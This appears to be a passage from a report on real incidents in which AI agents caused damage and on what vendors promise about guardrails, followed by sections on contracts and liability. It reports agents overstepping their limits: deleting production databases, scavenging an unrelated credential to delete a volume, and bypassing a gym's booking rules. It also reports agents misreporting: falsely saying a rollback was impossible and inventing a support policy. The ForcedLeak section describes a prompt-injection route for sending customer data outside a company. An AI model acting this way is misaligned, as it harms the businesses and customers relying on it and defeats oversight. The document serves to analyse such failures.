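PocketOS got its data back after two days, according to Computing, and Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Railway keeps separate copies at another site in case of hardware failure or disaster, whether or not the customer has set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the API deletion also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on the website. Crane complained that Railway couldn't tell him for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible, which is consistent with the data having survived. PocketOS's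 permanent losses were mostly time and customers' trust.

Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Railway's own system enforces this safeguard, which would have let Crane undo the PocketOS deletion once he noticed it. It doesn't stop an agent from overwriting records or copying them elsewhere, and it helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days. Railway also promised to review how it presents token scopes, which is a weaker response because it still relies on customers choosing well.

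Some of Railway's other statements show how easily a safeguard for one route can sound like a safeguard for all of them. Railway's Guardrails feature lets workspace administrators forbid certain actions to other members. At the time of Abdelwahab's post, its only two policies were about exposing services to the public internet, and neither would have stopped a deletion. Crane reports that Railway's chief executive reacted to the news by saying that it shouldn't be possible and that "We have evals for this". Abdelwahab describes such tests for Railway's own agent. If the chief executive meant those, they covered a different product from the one that deleted the volume.

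Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's dedicated connection for outside agents, which uses short-lived tokens limited to the projects a user selects. He writes that "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" because the connection offers only a fixed set of tools. This is better than keeping a permanent token in a file, but an agent can still apply a permitted tool to the wrong service. An agent that finds an old token on the same computer can also bypass the connection and call the API directly, as the agent in this incident did.

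Cursor and Anthropic had not publicly addressed their part in the deletion when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. Cursor later changed its default to the Auto-review mode described earlier, but its documentation doesn't link the change to PocketOS.

### Replit and the code freeze

Nine months earlier, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who founded a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit and posting about it as he went. Replit's users describe the software they want, and an AI agent builds it. Replit also hosts the finished program and its database. During a code freeze Lemkin had declared, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune reported that month.

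Replit advertised its service as "The safest place for vibe coding". Vibe coding means building software by conversation and leaving most of the implementation to the model. The slogan is a claim of overall safety and a comparison with other services, so it could have been true even if the agent could delete live data. A buyer might reasonably have assumed that the service at least kept an agent's development work away from the production database, but at the time it did not.

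The freeze was Lemkin's own safeguard. Software companies declare a freeze when they want no changes to a live system, and they usually enforce it by removing staff's ability to publish changes. Lemkin could only tell the agent about his, because Replit had no setting to enforce it. Fortune accurately describes the freeze as a measure "intended to prevent any changes to production systems", but the word "freeze" may have made the instruction sound stronger than it was.

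Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, while in development, had deleted data from the production database, and called this "unacceptable". The agent's statement that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results drew more attention but is not reliable evidence of the cause. Masad's account is enough to explain the failure, because an agent working on unfinished code could write to the live database and nothing outside the model stopped it.

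Lemkin recovered the data by rolling the database back to an earlier state. He nearly didn't try, because the agent had told him that a rollback would not work. He later told Fortune that he should have challenged what it said. Similarly, in the PocketOS case, Railway's website made usable backups look unavailable. A deployer can avoid relying on such information during an incident by practising a restore before launch and writing down the steps.

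Little evidence suggests that the slogan persuaded Lemkin to grant access. He was experimenting, and Replit supplied both the agent and the database, so he never issued a production credential as the hypothetical retailer would. He complained on X that nobody could use a tool in production if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database". This suggests that he was relying on his own instructions to the agent as a safeguard. The slogan may have encouraged him to put real data on the platform, but he doesn't say so.

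Masad announced three changes within days. Replit began to separate development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but not alter code. The separation is the most important change, provided the agent's development credential can't reach the production database. The planning mode gives users something closer to a real freeze, though they have to select it. In documentation from June 2026, Replit tells users that its agent creates checkpoints as it builds, "so you can always roll back". A customer with live data should test whether a checkpoint restores the database's contents as well as the code.

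### Amazon and Kiro

In the third case, Amazon was using its own coding agent, Kiro. The Financial Times reported that Kiro deleted and recreated an environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour interruption at AWS. The newspaper also reported a second incident involving an AI tool.

In a reply published the next day, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and denied that AI was the cause. An engineer's tools act on AWS under a role, a named set of permissions, and Amazon said the role involved was misconfigured. It called the event extremely limited. Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, failed, and only in one of AWS's 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

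The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the event a "brief service interruption" but gave no duration to compare with the 13 hours, and it did not deny that Kiro deleted and recreated the environment. A role that was too broad and an agent that chose a drastic repair could both have contributed, and the accounts differ mainly over which to blame. They do contradict each other about a second incident. Amazon published no detailed technical record of the December event with its reply, so outsiders can't check either account, and the company has an interest in protecting the reputations of Kiro and AWS.

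Amazon cited an approval step as a safeguard, saying that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Even if so, this could have offered little protection here, because the engineer may have approved the action or someone may have changed the default. An approval prompt also doesn't limit what the underlying role permits. If the engineer didn't realise how much the role permitted, they would have had difficulty judging the request.

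Amazon's remedy suggests that it saw this weakness. The company says it put "numerous safeguards" in place but names only one, mandatory peer review for production access. The requirement applies whether a change comes from an agent, a script or an employee, which fits Amazon's explanation of the incident. Peer review is still an approval step, however, and the experiments with human reviewers described earlier give reason to doubt its reliability if requests become frequent. Correcting the role itself would be more dependable.

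Neither account shows that Amazon's engineers gave Kiro access because it was supposed to request approval before acting. The Financial Times did report an internal target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding every week. Such a target doesn't require teams to give agents broad access, but it gives teams a reason to run agents with whatever permissions are already in place, with or without a guardrail claim.

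### The access-control explanation

Amazon's defence amounts to a general theory of these incidents, in which somebody left a credential or role too powerful, someone or something eventually misused it, and the AI agent's involvement was incidental. Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. Darren Guccione, chief executive of the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that the PocketOS deletion was "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post for the database-software company Prisma, calls such events tool failures rather than agent failures. Keeper and Prisma both sell products that fit their diagnoses, though the diagnoses may still be right.

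It helps to separate how often something attempts a destructive action from whether the system lets it through. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *p* the chance that the credential and the system permit one, and *L* the average loss when they do. The expected yearly loss is then

*a·p·L*.

Suppose a company's staff mistakenly try to delete the production database once every ten years and an agent does so once a year. If their credentials always permit the deletion and each deletion costs $100,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year from staff and $100,000 a year from the agent. In this invented example, the broad credentials and the agent's behavior both contribute to the loss. Credentials that can't delete the database would prevent both losses, so access control is the right place for the fix. Until the credentials are restricted, though, the agent accounts for most of the expected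 loss. Amazon's statement that any tool could have caused the same issue is about what the credentials permit, but a comparison with other tools also depends on how often each one attempts a destructive action.

The access-control explanation shows why the deletion at PocketOS succeeded and did so much damage. The earlier Railway customer lost a production volume through the same operation, apparently without an agent. The explanation is weaker on why the agent tried to delete PocketOS's volume. A conventional script with a mismatched credential would normally have stopped with an error. It wouldn't have searched unrelated files for another key and then chosen a deletion nobody had requested. The forgotten token had perhaps been harmless because nothing on the computer was likely to look for it and use it this way.

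Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point told ITPro that an agent needs its own least-privilege account and audit trail, which is a popular remedy. Such an account's file permissions might have kept the agent away from the token. But a narrow account on Railway alone would not have helped, because the agent used someone else's credential. PocketOS would also have had to remove stray keys from anywhere the agent could read.

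In the Replit case, the missing boundary between development and production was an access-control failure, as Masad effectively conceded. Building that boundary was Replit's responsibility. Lemkin had no production role to misconfigure, and he couldn't have turned on a separation that the product didn't yet offer, so the usual suggestion that the user should have set permissions more carefully fits this case poorly. He could have kept independent backups or used invented data, which are sensible precautions for an experiment.

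The explanation is most plausible for Kiro, where a large cloud company with its own engineers controlled the role. Even there, the evidence is mainly Amazon's own statements. A narrower role would have prevented Kiro from deleting the environment, and an engineer with the same role could have deleted it by hand. Amazon's reply doesn't address whether an engineer would have chosen to delete and recreate a live environment to fix the problem.

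Narrower credentials for agents would not prevent every incident of this kind. ITPro also mentions a breach at Meta, reported in March 2026, in which an engineer followed an agent's advice and exposed user data to colleagues who weren't authorised to see it. Because the engineer carried out the harmful action, the breach depended on the engineer's access and trust in the advice.

Other deletions have become public with much less detail. In a July 2026 post, Madden mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables in response to a warning about a database's structure, and another that deleted a database hosted on Amazon's cloud along with its snapshots, the saved copies from which the owner could have restored it. He gives no dates or company names, so readers cannot tell what safeguards the vendors had advertised or what the deployers believed. The second deletion would repeat the most avoidable part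 of the PocketOS case, in which one credential could destroy both the data and the backups.

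## Spending authority and customer-facing agents

PocketOS and Replit's user both got their data back. An agent's payments and promises can be harder to undo, because the other party may be entitled to keep the money or hold the company to what its agent said. The usual safeguards also differ from those for databases. A payment control checks who is paying whom and how much, while a customer-service safeguard checks the subject of an answer and the documents behind it. An agent can pass either check and still do something nobody authorised.

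### The subscription renewal

Invented figures make OpenAI's example of the agent that renews a document-signing subscription easier to analyse. A finance department lets an agent pay approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. The agent notices that a $4,800 subscription is about to lapse, which would hold up invoices, and renews it.

| Check by the payment software | Result | Question left open |
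|---|---|---|
| Is the agent's credential valid? | Yes | Does the agent's task include renewals? |
| Is the supplier approved? | Yes | Does the company still want this product? |
| Is the amount $5,000 or less? | Yes | How long does the contract run? |

If the contract runs for three years at $4,800 a year, the agent has committed the company to $14,400 through one permitted payment. OpenAI says the renewal should fall outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences. Lowering the payment limit to $4,000 would be a poor remedy because it would stop this renewal but also block ordinary invoices above $4,000, and it would still allow a $3,000 renewal.

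Many finance departments already use a better control by matching each invoice to a purchase order that an employee approved before the purchase. If the payment software rejects any invoice without an open purchase order, it pays routine invoices and blocks the renewal. OpenAI similarly recommends limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for a new commitment. It would let a second model flag doubtful payments, but not serve as the only protection against an action that must never happen automatically.

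Purchase orders help only if the agent can't create or approve them. Companies normally have different employees create and approve orders, a practice called segregation of duties. Mondaq's *Who Said ‘Buy’?*, a lawyers' article from October 2026, advises companies to ask whether their approval thresholds and segregation of duties still work when an agent starts the payment. A company that connects one agent to both its purchasing and payment systems may have removed this separation without anyone deciding to.

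### Limits on the number of payments

A limit on each payment doesn't limit how many payments the agent makes. With a $5,000 limit, an agent that pays every ten minutes for eight hours can spend 48 × $5,000, or $240,000. This could happen by accident if the payment service accepts each request but fails to send a confirmation, so the agent keeps retrying.

The obvious remedy is a total budget. If the agent has already spent *S* and the budget is *B*, the software allows a new payment *x* only if

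*S* + *x* ≤ *B*.

This requires an up-to-date value of *S*. Suppose the budget is $10,000, the company has spent $6,000, and two copies of the agent each request $3,000 at the same moment. Each check adds $3,000 to $6,000, gets $9,000, and approves the payment, so the company spends $12,000.

*Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026), an individual's draft proposal, points out that a signed token can't enforce a budget shared by several copies of an agent. The proposed software reserves the money before making the payment, then records the result. In the proposal's example, the first request would reserve $3,000 and the second would fail. The proposal also distinguishes a payment that was never sent from one whose outcome is unknown, because only a payment that was never sent is safe to repeat.

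### What payment schemes guarantee

Card networks and technology firms are developing schemes that let agents pay, but their customers are still hesitant. Mastercard cites a survey of 26,000 people in 16 countries in which 85% were open to an agent's help with shopping, but far fewer would let it complete a purchase. The schemes mostly target consumers, though Mastercard also promotes its scheme for corporate purchasing.

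Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. It has two modes, which let the user either approve the finished checkout or approve limits and leave the agent to shop. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes the second mode. The user approves the limits on a screen that the agent doesn't control, which creates a signed record called a mandate. When the agent tries to pay, a verifier, such as the payment processor, checks the signature and compares the payment with the limits. The verifier must reject the payment if it doesn't recognise one of the limits, which makes this a fairly strict enforced safeguard.

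AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists possible limits on the payee, the card or account, the amount, the date, the number of payments and the total budget, but not on the purpose. A user who allows repeat payments on demand, but leaves out the optional maximum number and budget, has limited only the size of each payment. A mandate can also be tied to a list of acceptable items, and one AP2 example specifies a particular shoe in a particular size. Such a list can stop an agent from buying the wrong product, but not from buying a listed product when nobody needs one.

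Even a simple spending limit can fail if its units are unclear. AP2's documentation defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples shows a maximum of 100.50. If one program wrote a $200 limit as 20,000 cents and another read the figure as dollars, the agent could spend up to $20,000.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) analysed the April 2026 version of AP2 and listed 48 threats, eight of which they rated high in at least one type of deployment. They had to build their own test system because no complete public deployment was available. They found that a valid signature doesn't ensure that a payment reflects the user's intent if someone manipulated the information the agent used before the transaction was signed. The signature only protects the transaction from later changes.

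Mastercard makes the strongest claim. In *Making agentic AI commerce a reality with embedded, trusted payments*, Fourez and Haymond (2025) write that the company's Agent Pay service "guarantees" that agents' transactions stay "aligned with the intent of its users". In March 2026, Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent, which records what a user authorised. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) says Verifiable Intent provides "cryptographic proof of authorization".

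Mastercard's draft specification, *Verifiable Intent* (2026), is more modest. It states that software verifies the amount, payee and merchant, while the product's name, brand, colour and size only provide context. Users can also restrict which items the agent may buy, so a precise enough product code might still enforce the size. When the user lets the agent shop alone, the approval lasts between 24 hours and 30 days, long enough for the user's needs to change. The specification can prove that the user approved certain limits, but it does not guarantee that a purchase matches what the user wanted.

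Visa describes controls to ensure that an agent's payments are "aligned with the user's original authenticated instructions". The agent receives a payment credential for a specific amount and merchant, and Visa checks that the merchant's request matches it. That should stop a merchant who tries to charge more. Visa also requires agent providers to register, and normally requires users to set up a passkey, a login tied to their device. Users can set dollar limits, merchant categories and approval prompts, which PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers* calls "guardrails that load directly into VisaNet", Visa's payment network.

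None of these checks can cover a condition that the user didn't think to state. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* gives the example of an agent that books a flight with the price, airline and dates the user specified. The ticket is nearly useless because the passenger has to clear customs and recheck bags during a one-hour connection.

The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 flags dispute risk gap in agentic commerce* reports that American Express has committed to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents on its network. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* said in November 2026 that no other card provider offered such protection. American Express does not promise to prevent these errors, but its commitment may be worth more to a buyer than a claim about intent, because American Express loses money if the agent gets a purchase wrong. A company would still need to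 check whether the commitment covers business cards and whether a renewal like the one in OpenAI's example counts as erroneous.

### Losses from agents that could spend

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of a valid order, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer accepted a token that the user may have approved weeks earlier, and the agent provider never shared the restriction. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists at a banking conference in November discussed the same problem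 for banks, which may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

A real case from February 2025 closely resembles the shirt example. Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen through his grocery account without asking him, for $31.43 including delivery and fees. OpenAI had said that Operator would ask for confirmation before placing an order, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. Fowler was testing the product for a column, so the case isn't evidence that OpenAI's claim persuaded him to connect his account.

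In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office as an experiment. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. In about a month, the shop's value fell from $1,000 to under $800. The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and staff talked it into discounts.

There appears to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 in which a company lost money after relying on a vendor's guardrail claim to give an agent payment authority. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that the hardest disputes will involve agents that acted within their configured limits, not fraud, but describes no actual loss. The lack of cases is only weak evidence that giving agents this authority is safe, because the practice is new and a company that pays the wrong invoice has little reason to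 announce it.

### What vendors of service agents promise

Vendors usually promise that a customer-service agent will answer from the company's documents, stay on permitted topics and hand difficult cases to staff. Salesforce makes a strong version of this promise, claiming that parameters and approved material will "guarantee" a consistent customer experience.

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's agent whether she can return a jacket she bought on sale 40 days ago. The harness searches the retailer's documents and finds a page that allows returns within 60 days but doesn't mention sale items. The agent tells her that she can. Store managers know that sale items can't be returned, but nobody has written this down.

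Each promised safeguard can work as designed here. Returns are a permitted topic, so the topic limit doesn't block the answer. The answer matches the document, so it passes the check that compares them. The agent appears to have a clear answer, so it doesn't hand the case to staff. The customer may then rely on the promise, as an Air Canada passenger did after the airline's chatbot misdescribed its refund rules.

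The retailer could fix the document, but other gaps could cause the same problem. When an answer would commit the retailer to paying, ordinary software could use the order record to decide whether the customer qualifies, then send a message that staff have approved. The agent would still work out what the customer wants, but it couldn't make up the terms. This makes the conversation less flexible, so it suits refunds and cancellations better than questions about how a jacket fits.

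### Cursor's invented policy

In April 2025, a customer service agent deployed by the maker of Cursor itself made a false statement. Cursor was logging some users out when they switched between computers. One of them asked customer support about it and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that a new security policy limited each subscription to one device, though no such policy existed. The user posted the reply online, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

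Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, apologised and explained that an AI support agent had written the reply. A change intended to make logins more secure had probably caused the problem. The company refunded the user and began labelling AI replies to support emails.

Nobody had attacked the agent, and any support agent should be able to handle the question it was asked. To do the damage, it needed only permission to write to customers without review, not access to accounts. Cursor hasn't published how many customers it lost. It also hasn't published which safeguards the agent had, so it is unclear whether a vendor's claim influenced the decision to let the agent reply without review.

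The new label at least gives customers a reason to treat an answer with caution, but it doesn't make the answer correct. Many deployers would have to add such a label themselves. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the 30 agents in their index don't disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI.

### Flaws in Agentforce and ServiceNow

A service agent on a large business platform usually has access to customer records, so a flaw in the platform can expose much more than one conversation. Security researchers have disclosed serious flaws in two platforms that vendors sell with built-in protections.

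In September 2025, the security company Noma Security disclosed a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce that it named ForcedLeak and rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected companies that collected sales enquiries through a public web form. An outsider could hide instructions in an enquiry, and an agent that later processed it could send customer data outside the company. Salesforce's Trust Layer was supposed to protect data passing between Salesforce and the language models, but this data left through the agent's output. A separate control restricted which web addresses could receive data, but the registration of one trusted address had expired, so anyone could buy it.

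Salesforce regained control of the address and that month began enforcing a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Noma had demonstrated the leak in a test, and neither company reported that anyone had used it against a real customer. The rule was still running as written after the address expired, which shows that an enforced safeguard also needs maintenance.

In January 2026, AppOmni, another security company, disclosed the ServiceNow flaw, which let an outsider who knew only a user's email address bypass normal login checks and impersonate that user. The outsider could then have an AI agent act with the user's permissions, which could be very broad if the user was an administrator. The flaw had a severity rating of 9.3 out of 10. In October 2025, a week after AppOmni reported the problem, ServiceNow had updated most of the systems it hosts. It also gave the fix to customers who host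 their own. ServiceNow said it knew of no attacks that had used the flaw.

ServiceNow's content guardrail could do little against this flaw, because the agent would have received an ordinary request that appeared to come from an authorised administrator. A buyer could still have been exposed with the guardrail set to block everything it detected.

### Agents that belong to customers

A company may also have to deal with agents that its customers send. *Guardrails Won't Always Stop Customer AI Agents. Is Your Enterprise Ready?* (Willing, 2026) describes an Australian case from August in which someone asked an agent to book a gym class. Without being asked, the agent found weaknesses in the gym's booking system, got around the limit on how far ahead members could book, and removed another customer from a waiting list.

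The gym couldn't have relied on guardrails in its own service agent, because the agent involved belonged to a customer, so its booking system had to reject the forbidden changes itself. Geoffrey Mattson, chief executive of the identity-security company SecureAuth, told Willing that "you can't put guardrails on" agents because they can get around them. This goes too far, since he then recommends narrowing what agents are authorised to do, which is also a guardrail. His advice makes more sense as a warning against relying on instructions and filters.

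### Widening a service agent's authority in stages

Willing lists the powers a company should control separately, including refunds, credits, account changes and messages to people outside the company. Separating them lets a company extend one power at a time. OpenAI's guide recommends the same gradual approach but gives no figures from a company that has followed it.

The retailer could start by letting its agent issue refunds of up to $20 while staff review every one afterwards. If the true rate of wrong refunds were 0.5%, the chance of seeing none in 600 would be 0.995^600, or about 5%. Finding none in 600 would therefore be reasonable evidence that the rate is below 0.5%, in which case the average loss would be at most 10 cents per refund. The retailer could then raise the limit to $50 and review another 600, since people who ask for $50 may behave differently from those who ask for $20.

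Even a run without failures is weak evidence of how the agent will handle customers who learn how to persuade it and tell others. A daily limit of $400 on all refunds would cap the resulting loss, if the payment system enforces the limit and counts refunds from every copy of the agent.

Anthropic's shop is a small example of improvement under tighter controls. In a second phase, described in December 2025, the company used newer models, gave the agent better tools, and made it follow procedures such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop largely stopped losing money, and Anthropic expanded the project to New York and London. A second AI agent, which acted as the shop's manager, was less reliable as an approval step. Discounts fell by about 80% after it started, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused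 them.

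## Who is responsible when an advertised safeguard fails

Suppose the retailer's agent wipes the live order database even though the vendor said destructive actions were blocked. The retailer has to pay for the recovery straight away, and whether it can pass on any of the cost depends mainly on its contract with the vendor. Vendors usually promise much less in their contracts than in their advertising.

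### What vendors advertise and what they sign

Anysphere tells users of its product Cursor, "By default, terminal commands need your approval." In its *Master Services Agreement* for business customers, the company warrants that the product will "perform substantially in accordance with the Documentation", meaning manuals, guides and technical documents. A customer could argue that the sentence about approval is part of the documentation, so a fault that skipped the approval step would breach the warranty. An advertising slogan probably wouldn't count as documentation. A salesperson's assurance wouldn't help much either, because the agreement supersedes all earlier representations, "whether written or oral".

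The same documentation calls Cursor's run modes "best-effort guardrails", so Anysphere might not be in breach if a command got past one. Apart from the narrow warranty, Anysphere provides the product "as is" and gives no warranty that it is secure.

Even a customer that proved a breach might recover very little. The agreement excludes liability for lost data, revenue or profits, and caps most other liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but the exclusion for lost data has no such exception. If the retailer paid $400 a month and an agent destroyed data worth $50,000, the cap would be $4,800, and the exclusion might leave the retailer with nothing. For customers without a business agreement, Anysphere's *Terms of Service* cap liability at the greater of $100 and six months' fees, which would be $2,400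 at the same monthly fee.

Under both contracts, a customer that enables a feature that runs code without manual review is "solely responsible" for the consequences, including outages and data loss. This rule was fairly clear when Cursor asked before every command, because a customer who switched off approval took the risk. The rule is less clear now because the default is Auto-review, in which a language model approves some commands. Anysphere could argue that the customer chose to use Auto-review, and the customer could reply that it never enabled anything.

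A June 2025 update to Anysphere's terms made users bear all the risks of using the model's suggestions, according to *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts* (Schneider, 2025).

Anthropic reports that the filter in Claude Code blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a large test. However, its *Commercial Terms of Service* give business customers no warranty that its products will match their documentation, and make those customers responsible for deciding "where human review is appropriate". A company that replaces a human reviewer with the filter therefore does so at its own risk. Customers must also warn their own users that factual statements from the model may be false, a duty a retailer could easily overlook when it launches a service agent.

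OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement had a documentation warranty like Anysphere's. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that a later version took effect on 1 January 2026, so the OpenAI row below is a historical comparison.

| Contract | Warranty about how the product works | What the customer answers for | General liability cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anysphere, business agreement | Substantially matches the documentation | Effects of code that runs without manual review | 12 months' fees |
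| Anysphere, standard terms | None | The same | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, commercial terms | None | Whether outputs suit the use and need human review | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, May 2025 agreement | Matches the documentation in all material respects | All use of outputs, and checking that they are accurate and appropriate | 12 months' payments |

The three business agreements give customers more protection on intellectual property. If someone sues a customer claiming the product infringes a copyright, for example, the vendor will generally defend the customer, and the cap doesn't apply. Vendors can evidently accept large liabilities. They can reasonably treat the two risks differently, though, since a vendor controls what it trains its model on but not which credential the retailer gives the agent.

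The May 2025 agreement required customers to cover OpenAI against third-party claims arising from applications they had built on its services. If a shopper had sued OpenAI over something the retailer's agent did, the retailer might have had to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages.

Standard terms can also discourage buyers from testing a safeguard. Anysphere forbids customers to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate" its service, and a customer that breaks this rule loses the protection of the liability cap. The retailer can still use a copy of its own database to try operations the safeguard is meant to block, but it should get written permission before attacking the vendor's filter.

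### How shared responsibility divides the work

Cloud companies have long used "shared responsibility" to mean that the vendor secures the service and the customer secures its own use of it. OpenAI applies this idea to AI agents in its enterprise guide, saying that whoever deployed an agent "remains responsible for the outcome".

The division of responsibility depends on who runs the agent. If the deployer runs it on its own infrastructure, it manages the credentials, the access controls and the software around the model, while the vendor supplies the model. If the vendor runs the agent, it takes on more of the security work, including keeping customers' data separate. The deployer still decides who may use the agent, what it can reach and which actions need approval. A vendor that stores credentials has to protect them, but the deployer has to check that they don't allow too much access.

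This works well as a list of tasks. In the retailer's case, the vendor should fix a fault in its deletion filter and the retailer should narrow the database account's permissions. It works less well as a rule for dividing a loss, because the damage may have required both failures. Either party can then truthfully say that the other could have prevented the deletion.

A lawyers' article on Mondaq about the PocketOS deletion blames poor governance and places responsibility "squarely" on the controls around the agent. Yet three of the four failures it lists, including the lack of a confirmation step before deletion, at least partly concern how Railway designed its service. PocketOS could not have added that step to Railway's API. Good governance by PocketOS would have helped a great deal, but it would have had to make up for weaknesses in a vendor's product.

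### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer who relied on an agent's promise doesn't have to work out which company was at fault. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told a passenger.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that travellers could apply for the reduced fare after their trip, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused a refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

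Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The much-quoted idea of a chatbot as a separate entity is his interpretation, not the airline's wording. He ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

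To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed to the correct page, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

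The decision is a warning to companies whose agents deal with customers, but its authority is limited. Business Law Today notes that it was not a court decision. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms without producing them, so Rivers never had to decide whether a clearly worded disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model.

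No vendor took part in the case. If another company had supplied the chatbot, Air Canada would have needed a separate claim under its contract with that company. Under terms like those in the table, it would have had to find a promise the vendor had broken and then overcome the exclusions and the cap. A loss of C$812 would hardly have justified hiring a lawyer. If a chatbot gave the same answer to 10,000 passengers, the loss could be large, and the airline would face the same contractual obstacles.

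### Claims against vendors

There appears to be no published ruling in which a deployer recovered money from an AI agent's vendor because an advertised guardrail failed. The closest later case is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a US federal court ruled in July 2024 that job applicants could pursue discrimination claims against the maker of software that employers used to screen them. The judge accepted that the vendor might be liable as the employers' agent in the legal sense. However, the claim was not brought by a company that had bought the software, and the ruling only allowed the case to continue.

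Vendors may have compensated customers despite the absence of rulings. Anthropic requires binding arbitration, which is usually private, and OpenAI's May 2025 agreement did too. A vendor may also settle privately or give an important customer free service. Anysphere sends disputes to Texas courts, where a claim would be more visible, but the two sides must first try to settle.

### When a claim becomes deceptive

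A contract can limit what a vendor owes a customer, but it doesn't make a false advertisement lawful. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision, without proving that the vendor meant to mislead them. A vendor must also have a reasonable basis for a measurable claim before making it. Vague praise is harder to challenge, so advertising a percentage carries more legal risk than promising "confidence".

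Schools that bought AI-powered security scanners from Evolv Technologies were in a similar position to companies that buy guardrails, because they relied on a safety product to protect other people. In 2024, the FTC alleged that Evolv had exaggerated the scanners' ability to detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. The settlement barred Evolv from making unsupported claims and allowed some schools to cancel their contracts.

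Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged in 2025 that the tool had been developed for academic writing and was only 53% accurate on general text. A vendor would take a similar risk if it tested a filter on chat messages and advertised the result as the share of harmful database commands the filter stops.

DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle FTC charges over its advertised "robot lawyer." A large part of the problem was the company's alleged failure to test whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. None of these three cases concerned an AI agent's guardrails, and all ended in settlements, so they show how the FTC reasons more than what a court would decide. The FTC opened an inquiry into AI companies in 2026, but an open inquiry doesn't establish that any of them deceived customers.

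FTC action mostly protects future buyers and rarely compensates a company for a lost database. The retailer could itself sue for misrepresentation, but it would normally have to show that it had relied on the vendor's statement. That would be difficult if the only entry in its approval records is "remaining risk low". The retailer would have better evidence if its staff had recorded the vendor's claim and noted that they would have refused write access without it. The clause replacing earlier representations could still weaken the case.

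### Deployers' duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act gives deployers their own duties when they use a "high-risk" system, such as one that screens job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. An agent that edits clothing orders would probably not count as high-risk.

A deployer of a high-risk system has duties that it can't meet by citing an advertised guardrail. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and representative. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

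The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including the levels at which it was tested and the circumstances that could reduce them. A deployer could then compare this information with its own use of the system. A deployer that changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk also takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to a company that bought an agent to schedule interviews and then let it reject applicants.

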